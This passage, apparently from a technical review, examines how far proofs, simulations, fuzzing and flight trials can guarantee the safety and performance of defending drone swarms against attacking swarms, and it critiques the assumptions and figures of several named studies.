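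For 50 against 50, the method needs 2,500 lookups in the solved pair game, plus a matching that standard algorithms find quickly. It gives a worst-case guarantee of property 3 with r = m − q, and the result depends on the sizes of both forces, which the zero-one abstraction could not represent. The guarantee applies to one starting arrangement at a time, so to cover a set of them, Blue's designers would have to show that each one has a large enough matching. *Geometric Coherence via Weighted Matching for 3D Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reach-Avoid Games* (2026) applies weighted matching in three dimensions with players of different kinds.

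### What the matching leaves out

The bound does not account for defenders working together. Suppose the site has two gates so far apart that one defender can't cover both. An attacker between them can always choose the unguarded gate, so neither of two defenders can stop it alone, and the graph has no connections. But together they can keep it out by guarding one gate each. The bound also credits each defender with at most one attacker, so with 50 defenders and 100 attackers it can never be lower than 50, even if each defender has time to catch two attackers in turn.

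Adding teams of two defenders would make the bound tighter but require much more computation. A game with three players has six dimensions, so the same grid would have 2,025 times as many points and take about six weeks to solve at the laptop's rate. Choosing the best assignment also becomes NP-hard when some attackers need two defenders. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) studies two defenders working together against one attacker when the defenders receive their information late. It also simulates a matching of three against three.

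The guarantee remains true despite this kind of caution, but it can fail against an armed opponent because Chen and colleagues' model assumes that attackers can't destroy defenders. Suppose A3, the unmatched attacker in the example, shoots down D1. A1 can then reach the target along with A3, so two attackers get through instead of one. If Red can destroy at most d defenders, the bound becomes m − q + d, because each loss frees at most one matched attacker. The limit d has to come from the adversary model, for instance from the number of shots Red carries. If Red can destroy every matched defender, the bound guarantees only that no more than m attackers get through.

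The guarantee also fails if one attacker can draw off several defenders. A single Red drone that confused ten defenders could leave ten attackers unopposed. A defender that keeps to its assigned attacker can't be lured away, but it has to know which attacker that is. If D1 and D2 both mistake A3 for their own target, A1 and A2 are unopposed and all three attackers may get through.

Decoys that Blue can't distinguish from armed drones are a problem even if every defender stops its assigned attacker. Suppose Red sends 25 armed drones and 50 decoys against 50 defenders. Matching each defender to a different attacker still leaves 25 attackers unmatched, and these could be the 25 armed drones.

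Defenders in this model can also fly through each other. Real defenders have to keep apart, and one that swerves to avoid a companion may lose its winning position against its attacker. To guarantee both that defenders win their pair games and that they don't collide, Blue's designers would have to solve those games again, allowing for such detours.

### Checking pairs in flight

Researchers have tested pairwise separation on real drones outdoors, which is unusual. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* reviews 330 papers on swarms and robot teams, of which only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% used more than three drones. It also reports 140 outdoor flights of its own, including six swarm flights of eight drones.

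Every half second, each drone calculates its reachable set, a box containing all the positions and velocities it could have over the next four seconds, given its current motion and possible GPS errors. The drone broadcasts this box and compares it with the boxes it receives. If its box overlaps another, a collision is possible and the drone brakes. Each drone checks only the pairs it belongs to, without a central computer.

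To test this, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The drones detected the danger in all 140 attempts to cause a collision, on average 3.2 seconds ahead. If the attempts are treated as independent trials, this result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

The radio was the weak point, because each drone received on average only about 60% of the expected messages. The researchers calculated a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, that at least one of five successive messages gets through. This assumes that losses are independent, but interference or jamming can block five messages in a row. Even with independent losses, about one dangerous encounter in 98 would go undetected.

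The messages also have to arrive in time. The formula for the longest allowable interval between checks should subtract the broadcast delay from the four-second horizon, because a later message leaves less time to react. The paper adds the delay instead, which contradicts the equation the formula comes from. With a typical delay of half a second, the corrected limit is 0.875 seconds, so checking every half second is fast enough. With the longest measured delay, 2.77 seconds, the limit is 0.31 seconds, so if checks ran every half second, the last of the five messages would arrive too late.

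The paper also calculates how many drones the onboard computer could handle. In each interval, a drone has to calculate and encode its own box once, then decode and compare a box from every other drone. This gives

$$N\le\frac{T_v-\tau_{rs}-\tau_e}{\tau_d+\tau_c}+1,$$

where T_v is the half-second interval and the τ terms are the times for these four tasks. The paper's answer is 3,968 drones. It says it used the longest times from the first phase of flights, but those times give a lower figure, and the second phase gives a much lower one:

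| Longest time measured | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate own box (τ_rs) | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Encode it (τ_e) | 0.016 ms | 0.0076 ms |
| Decode one message (τ_d) | 0.13 ms | 0.072 ms |
| Compare one box (τ_c) | 0.012 ms | 0.71 ms |
| Broadcast delay | 0.97 s | 2.77 s |
| Ceiling from the formula | 3,409 drones | 633 drones |

Rounding in the published times is too small to explain the gap between 3,409 and 3,968. The researchers made the box calculation about three times faster between the phases, but a drone does it only once per interval. The slowest comparison took about 60 times longer than before, and a drone has to make a comparison for each of the other drones in the swarm.

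The researchers say that the radio network would fail well before the processor. Eight drones send 16 messages a second, while 633 drones would send 1,266. If all 633 took turns on one channel, each would have less than 0.8 milliseconds per message.

This method needs every neighbor to broadcast its reachable set, which Red will not do. Blue could estimate a Red drone's set from its observed position and top speed, but the estimate would have to cover every direction the drone might turn. At 10 meters per second for four seconds, the set is a circle with a 40-meter radius and an area of about 5,000 square meters, almost two-thirds of the area used in the flight tests. In a close fight, Blue's drones would brake constantly, which would make them easy targets. If messages weren't authenticated, Red could also stop Blue's drones by broadcasting false reachable sets.

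### Barrier functions for many agents

Calculating reachable sets during the flight isn't the only way to keep drones apart. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, with unsafe states below zero. The designer then proves that the controller always satisfies

$$\dot h(x)+\alpha\,h(x)\ge 0,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly, but when it reaches zero it can't fall any further. A system that starts with h at or above zero therefore never becomes unsafe. For two round drones of radius r that can stop instantly, h could be the squared distance between their centers minus (2r)². For drones that need time to brake, it also has to take their velocities into account.

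Zhang and colleagues use one function, h, for swarms of any size. It takes a drone's state and the states of its neighbors within sensing range. Only a limited number of drones fit in that range without colliding, so the input has a maximum size even in a huge swarm. A neighbor at the very edge of the range must have no effect on h, so that h doesn't jump when drones enter or leave the range. They prove that if h meets these requirements and satisfies the barrier condition in every possible state, no drones collide, whatever the size of the swarm.

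The theorem doesn't show that a trained neural network is such a function. Zhang and colleagues train one network to represent h and another to control the drones, and penalize violations of the condition in sampled states. For most of their models, they label a state safe if a simulation from it runs for 32 steps without a collision. They say it is "difficult, if not impossible" to verify formally that the learned system is always safe.

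They trained with eight agents and simulated up to 1,024. The safety rate, the share of agents that never collide, stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 agents. At 80%, about 200 of 1,024 agents collide, so the claim that no two agents collide is false for that run. In less crowded tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of 1,024 agents reached their goals without a collision. The team also flew up to eight small drones, and six drones exchanged places 32 times without a collision. The condition also assumes that all neighbors follow the same learned policy, which Blue can ensure for its own drones but not for Red's.

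Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, criticize this earlier work for lacking formal verification. Their method also trains neural networks, but then uses a verification tool to search for states that violate the conditions. Any violations found are added to the training data, and training and search repeat until the tool finds none. Each agent has its own conditions, which depend only on its neighbors, so the tool can check one agent at a time.

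Their experiments use four robots in formation and a platoon of one lead vehicle and three followers. To extend the proof to the real system, the method adds a margin for model error. Part of this margin is the largest error measured at points on a grid, so the proof also relies on the error being no larger between those points. Zhou and colleagues say their certificates can transfer from small systems to larger ones with the same local structure, but their formal definition matches each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one. As written, the theorem therefore doesn't cover a system with more agents than the verified one.

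In *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate a quadratic barrier function instead of using a neural network, and prove the condition by writing an expression as a sum of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the proof covers every state in the model. It also holds for all disturbances up to a fixed size, whatever causes them. Agents may disconnect from the network to save bandwidth, and each reconnects before its estimate of the whole system could become too inaccurate.

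This design reduces the number of calculations that depend on which agents are connected from the order of 2^N (about 10^15 for 50 agents) to the order of N, where N is the number of agents. The barrier function still depends on the state of the whole system, and the proof also includes every agent's error in estimating that state. For 50 drones with three position and three velocity coordinates each, the condition would have 15,600 variables. Wei and colleagues tested their method on four connected microgrids (small local power networks).

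| Study | Designed for | Run on | Proved | Tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 agents in training | up to 1,024 simulated, 8 flown | any swarm size is safe if the function is valid | whether the learned function is valid |
| Zhou and colleagues | 4 vehicles | 4 simulated | the conditions that the verification tool confirms imply safety | model error between grid points |
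| Wei and colleagues | 4 microgrids | 4 simulated | safety of a linear model under limited disturbances | performance on a nonlinear model |

None of these experiments includes an opposing team. To use a barrier function against Red, Blue's designers would have to prove that its condition holds for every move the adversary model allows. If Red and Blue drones are equally fast, a Blue drone in open space can keep its distance from one Red drone by flying directly away. But if a second Red drone is on the opposite side, also at the minimum distance, flying away from one means flying toward the other, and if Blue goes sideways, both can close in. Each Blue-Red pair has a valid barrier function, but no single move satisfies both conditions. Blue would have had to move away earlier, so it needs a barrier function that covers both Red drones together.

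## Simulated and flown swarm engagements

A simulation can include details that make a proof very hard, such as drones that need time to accelerate, weapons that lose accuracy with distance, and forces that shrink as they fight. But each run covers only one combination of force sizes, starting position, Red behavior, and sequence of hits and misses, while a full worst-case guarantee covers every combination the model allows.

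### Keeping destroyed drones out of the fight

Much of the published work comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and its collaborators. In several of their simulations, Red attacks a site that Blue defends, and the acceleration of each Red drone is the sum of four terms:

$$\ddot x_i=\sum_{j\neq i} w_j\,F_{\text{Red}}(x_i-x_j)+\sum_{l} w_l\,F_{\text{Blue}}(x_i-s_l)+K\,\frac{h-x_i}{\|h-x_i\|}-b\,\dot x_i$$

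Here x, s and h are the positions of the Red drones, the Blue drones and the site. The first term keeps Red drones together without letting them collide, and the second pushes them away from Blue drones. The third pulls them toward the site, and the last is drag. The weights w set how strongly each of the other drones affects drone i.

Each drone also has a chance of being destroyed at every moment, which rises as its enemies get closer. A computer can draw these losses at random, repeat the fight many times and average the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. A destroyed drone then has weight 0 and a surviving one has weight 1. Random losses make it hard to calculate the best flight paths for Blue, however, so Tsatsanifos, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling and Control of Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements*, tried three substitutes without randomness. In each, a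 drone has a survival probability that falls during the fight:

| Model | Weight of a drone with a 60% survival probability | Weight of a drone with a 1% survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Threshold at 50% | 1 | 0 |

The substitute models were tested on a fight between 50 Blue and 50 Red drones in which Red's weapons had a 10% longer range. With the same Blue flight paths, the weighted and threshold models came close to the average of 200 random runs. The uncoupled model greatly overestimated the site's chance of survival. In that model, Blue drones that were almost certainly destroyed did almost no further damage, but Red drones still swerved to avoid them.

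Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, call this error "ghost herding". They found it again in a fight of 200 Blue drones against 2,066 Red ones. They then calculated the smallest Blue force that would almost certainly save the site from 50 attackers:

| Model | Red has a 10% longer range | Blue has a 10% longer range |
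|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 21 | 21 |
| Weighted | 52 | 37 |
| Threshold | 65 | 30 |

The uncoupled model gives the same answer whichever side has the better weapons. An optimizer returns the plan that scores best in the model, even if the plan works only because of a mistake in the model. The other two models also disagree with each other, and neither is always more cautious. None of the six figures comes from random runs. Walton and colleagues checked four points against random runs, and the results agreed well. Both of the better models predicted that the site would fall at two of these points and survive at the other two.

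The weighted model can still give wrong results because it replaces each drone with an average. Suppose a Blue drone has an even chance of being alive, and turning an attacker away takes 60% of a live drone's push. The weighted model gives the drone 50% of its push, so the attacker never turns away, although it does in half of random runs.

Walton and colleagues also assume that Blue knows Red's coordination and weapons or can estimate them. They haven't calibrated the model on real engagements, so they say the counts aren't force requirements for any real system.

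### From many simulated battles to one curve

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated battles of 30 to 400 Blue drones against 50 to 100 Red ones. Red again flies toward the site and steers around Blue. Blue flies toward the center of Red's formation, and every drone fires at its nearest enemy. For each combination of force sizes, rates of fire and weapon ranges, they averaged the results from five random starting arrangements. They measured the fraction P of Red drones that survived, and counted a battle as a success for Blue only if P was zero.

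Small differences in the rules had effects that were hard to predict. In a battle of 40 against 40 with identical weapons, Red destroyed the site and every Blue drone. The two sides reacted to each other in the same way, except that only Red avoided its opponents.

The results fell close to a single curve:

$$P\approx\frac12\left[1-\tanh\left(\ln\frac{n}{m_{\text{eff}}}\right)\right],\qquad m_{\text{eff}}\approx A\,m\left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{Red}}}{\lambda_{\text{Blue}}}\right)^{0.6}$$

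Here m_eff is Red's effective size, λ is a side's rate of fire, and A depends on the weapon ranges. Doubling the Blue drones' rate of fire reduces Red's effective size by only about a third, and doubling their number helps Blue more. If Blue's range is very short, A rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000, even though every weapon in the model loses effect smoothly with distance. Clark and colleagues think the range at which this rise occurs is related to the distance at which Red starts to avoid Blue.

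The curve is a poor guide to property 3, which limits how many Red drones reach the site. Clark and colleagues say that Blue wins at about n = 2m_eff. But with a natural logarithm, the formula simplifies to

$$P\approx\frac{1}{1+(n/m_{\text{eff}})^2},$$

which is 20% at that point, or ten survivors out of 50 attackers. The curve doesn't fall to one survivor in 50 until n = 7m_eff, and it never reaches zero. The simulated values may fall faster, since Clark and colleagues say that the exact form of the curve isn't crucial. In that case, though, the formula can't show how many Blue drones it takes to stop the last attacker. They also say that their exponents belong to these particular models and aren't universal laws.

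### How many runs are enough

Suppose Blue's program fails with probability p in each run. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Under the rule of three, if N runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because at a higher rate, N runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time.

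The limit is 1.5% for 200 clean runs. The same calculation gives the 2% figure for the 140 outdoor collision tests described in the previous section. The approximation is too rough for five runs, for which the exact limit is 45%. So even if no attacker survives in any of the five battles that Clark and colleagues average, the chance of a survivor in another battle with the same settings could be almost one half, judging by those five alone.

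It takes about three million runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a million fights. Demir and Ure (2022) report in *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation* that a laptop needed 0.025 seconds for each step of a simulation with 100 drones. If a fight lasts 100 steps, three million runs would take the laptop almost three months.

The rule applies only to fights drawn at random in the same way as the tests. Suppose Blue always loses to one unusual Red formation, which the simulator generates once in 10,000 runs on average. The chance of completing 3,000 runs without a Blue loss is then 74%, and in that case the rule correctly puts the failure rate below 0.1%. But a Red commander who discovers the formation can win every fight by using it.

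### When a small change alters the outcome

Results from similar settings can make up for having few runs of each, as long as the outcome changes gradually from one setting to the next. In collisions between swarms, it can change abruptly. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2021), in *Critical transition for colliding swarms*, simulated two unarmed swarms, with 100 agents in all, flying toward each other. Every agent in both swarms obeys the same equation:

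$$\ddot r_i=(\alpha-\beta|\dot r_i|^2)\,\dot r_i-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla_{r_i} U(|r_j-r_i|)$$

The first term brings each agent to a cruising speed. The second makes agents repel each other at close range and attract each other farther away, and the coupling λ sets the strength of both effects. Hindes and colleagues tried about 15,000 combinations of λ and the sideways offset between the swarms' paths.

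When λ was below 0.13, the swarms usually separated after colliding, and they did not circle together at any offset. Above 0.13, the swarms captured each other at some offsets and circled a fixed point. This happened in head-on collisions only when λ was above about 0.19, and at an offset of 7 units only when λ was above about 0.35.

The change is abrupt because the two swarms have no stable orbit around each other below the critical coupling. At the critical value, a stable orbit and an unstable one appear together in a saddle-node bifurcation. For two single agents, this bifurcation gives a rigorous lower limit on the coupling needed for circling. Hindes and colleagues estimated the limit for whole swarms by treating each swarm as a rigid disk, and the estimates agreed with their simulations.

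Tests at λ = 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 would therefore not show that the swarms can start to circle at 0.13. Even with λ fixed at 0.16, the swarms don't circle after a head-on collision but do at some other offsets, although every agent follows the same rules.

Schwartz (2023), in *The Chaotic Milling Behaviors of Interacting Swarms After Collision*, analyzed the circling that follows a capture and found evidence of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until individual paths become unpredictable. The center of the combined swarm still stays in place, so a claim about the group can hold even if nobody can predict a particular agent's position.

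### Results that depend on one opponent

Blue may know what kind of rules Red follows but not their exact parameter values. Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Adversarial Swarms with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this problem with ten Blue drones and 100 Red ones. They used two models of how Red's drones move together, and in both the drones steer toward the site and away from Blue.

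Flight paths calculated for one assumed set of numbers sometimes failed badly when a sensitive number, such as the range of Red's weapons or the distance at which Red avoids Blue, was slightly wrong. Paths chosen to work well on average over a range of values were much more reliable for most of the sensitive numbers. The researchers varied only one number at a time, using 11 values in one example. The first model has seven uncertain numbers, so testing every combination of 11 values would take over 19 million simulations for each set of flight paths.

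A good average also doesn't guarantee a good worst case. If Blue never loses at 10 of the 11 values but loses 55% of fights at the last one, the average failure rate is only 5%, even though Red may be able to choose that last value.

Uzun and Üre (2020), in *A Probabilistic Guidance Approach to Swarm-to-Swarm Engagement Problem*, prove a limit on the expected number of Red drones that reach a base. In their model, each Red drone moves between cells of a map with fixed probabilities. Blue knows these probabilities and Red's current distribution, so it can calculate where Red is likely to go and send its drones there. Opposing drones in the same cell eliminate each other one for one. The proof assumes that Red keeps to the known probabilities, so it does not apply if Red reacts to Blue's formation.

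Demir and Ure wanted a method that doesn't require Blue to know Red's strategy, so they trained Blue by reinforcement learning while Red flew set attack patterns. In the three scenarios they illustrate, 50 or 100 Blue drones eliminated all 50 Red drones. Blue's program had no description of Red's strategy, but it had practiced against the same kinds of attack. Demir and Ure say the program still needs testing against an intelligent enemy, and they suggest training two programs against each other. Jeloka and colleagues did this in the mean-field work described earlier, but their trained policies have no worst-case guarantee either.

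Changing how Red behaves could reverse many of these results:

| Study | Red in the tests | A Red force that the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsanifos and colleagues | flies to the site and swerves away from Blue | ignores Blue and flies straight on |
| Clark and colleagues, battle simulations | flies to the site as a group and swerves away from Blue | splits up or waits |
| Walton and colleagues, 2021 | follows one of two movement models with one number uncertain | differs in several numbers at once |
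| Uzun and Üre | moves with fixed probabilities that Blue knows | changes the probabilities during the fight |
| Demir and Ure | flies set attack patterns | reacts to what Blue does |

In the study by Tsatsanifos and colleagues, Blue's calculated flight paths rely partly on herding Red away from the site, which has no effect on drones that don't swerve.

Blue could try to identify Red's strategy during the fight. Walton and colleagues (2026) describe work by Peltier and colleagues on a neural network that classifies an attacking swarm's behavior as one of four tactics, based on its movements. This could help Blue choose a plan, but it again assumes that Red will use one of the four. Red might use a fifth, or imitate one of the four to mislead Blue.

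### Searching for failures

A tester can search for fights that Blue loses instead of drawing fights at random. Fuzzing is one such search, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and uses the results to choose new ones. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues describe a fuzzer for drone swarms that adds hostile drones to a simulated mission and varies where they start and how they move. The hostile drones try to disrupt the mission without touching the swarm.

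The fuzzer SWARMFLAWFINDER chooses its tests by measuring how much each object influences the swarm. It repeats a test without the hostile drone, then without each of the other objects in turn, and records how the swarm drones' positions change. For the next test, it makes a small change if the pattern of influence is new and a larger change if it resembles an earlier pattern. Ordinary fuzzers look for inputs that make a program execute new parts of its code. This doesn't work well for drones because they run through most of their code within a few tests, and differences in their behavior come from the values that the code processes.

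In one mission, four drones use an algorithm called Adaptive Swarm to carry an object on strings. Each drone chooses its direction by summing a pull toward the goal and pushes away from nearby objects. The fuzzer found a case in which a hostile drone's presence changed this sum and sent the lead drone into a moving obstacle it would otherwise have avoided. Jung and colleagues reproduced the crash with real drones in a laboratory. The pairwise collision rules in the previous section can fail in a similar way.

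Simulation tests revealed 42 flaws in four algorithms for navigation, search and rescue missions, and the developers confirmed all of them. Each failure shows that the program is unsafe in that simulation, just as a model checker's counterexample shows that a formal model is unsafe.

Finding no failure doesn't prove that the program is safe. The fuzzer can't test every possible position and angle, and it stops at a time limit, which was 24 hours in the Adaptive Swarm example. The rule of three can't give an upper bound on the failure rate either, because it assumes independent tests, and the fuzzer chooses each test based on earlier ones.

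A fuzzer also covers only the kinds of interference its designers include. SWARMFLAWFINDER doesn't test false GPS signals, for example. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a fuzzer that does, tested on simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Its success rate ranged from 28% to 100%, depending on the swarm's configuration and control algorithm. Testing took longer for larger swarms. In all but one setting, the false signals that caused a failure were briefer in larger swarms, so adding drones didn't necessarily make the swarm more robust.

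The autopilot, the software that flies each drone, can also have flaws. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports 105 previously unknown logic flaws in two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. Some commands skip the check against the geofence, the electronic boundary of the area where a drone may fly. A timing error can make a PX4 drone continue to its next waypoint when it should pause.

The earlier proofs of property 1, that no Blue drone leaves its area, assumed that a pursuing drone turns back at the boundary. They remain correct for the model, but they don't apply to a real drone if the geofence flaw in its autopilot lets it cross. The pause flaw raises a similar problem for property 2, because a drone may receive a recall order and still not obey it.

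### Engagements between real drones

Flight trials test radios, sensors and aircraft that a simulation can only approximate. Clark and colleagues describe the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, a live exercise that DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, organized in 2017. Each team from the US military academies had up to 25 drones with model weapons. The teams' objectives included destroying the other team's drones and controlling airspace.

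The teams could choose among several control algorithms. Swarms performed better when the algorithm assigned different targets to different drones than when each drone pursued its nearest enemy. Success also depended heavily on the number of drones. Clark and colleagues say that repeating such exercises with many force sizes and types of drone would be prohibitively expensive. By the rule of three, showing that a program fails in less than 1% of battles would take 300 battles without a failure, all against opponents chosen in the same way.

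In a further set of simulations based on the contest, Clark and colleagues replaced the armed opposing team with drones that don't shoot or react to their pursuers. Each Red drone flies away at constant speed in a random direction. Blue eventually catches every one, so the simulations measure only how long this takes. They can help compare Blue's pursuit algorithms but can't estimate Blue's chance of winning the contest.

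Swarm engagements flown with real drones may still use simulated weapons. Walton and colleagues point out that if software decides at random which drones to declare destroyed, an experiment repeats the modelers' assumption about losses instead of testing it. They cite flights with small quadrotors in which defenders herded attackers. These flights support the assumption that one group can steer another, but they don't show how many drones would survive real weapons.

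The recent Chinese and Ukrainian tests mentioned at the beginning were no larger than the 2017 contest, and all of them were far smaller than the largest simulation, which had 2,066 attackers.

The number of drones in the air doesn't show whether they are acting as a swarm. If fifty pilots attack the same site with fifty drones, people make the decisions, and no single program describes how the force will behave. In coordinated autonomy, the drones' own software divides up the work and responds to what other drones do. Many real operations may fall between these cases, for instance when a person chooses the targets and software flies the drones to them. To compare a trial or a battle with a formal model, an engineer would need to know which decisions the software made, what information each drone had, and whether the opposing force was free to change its behavior.
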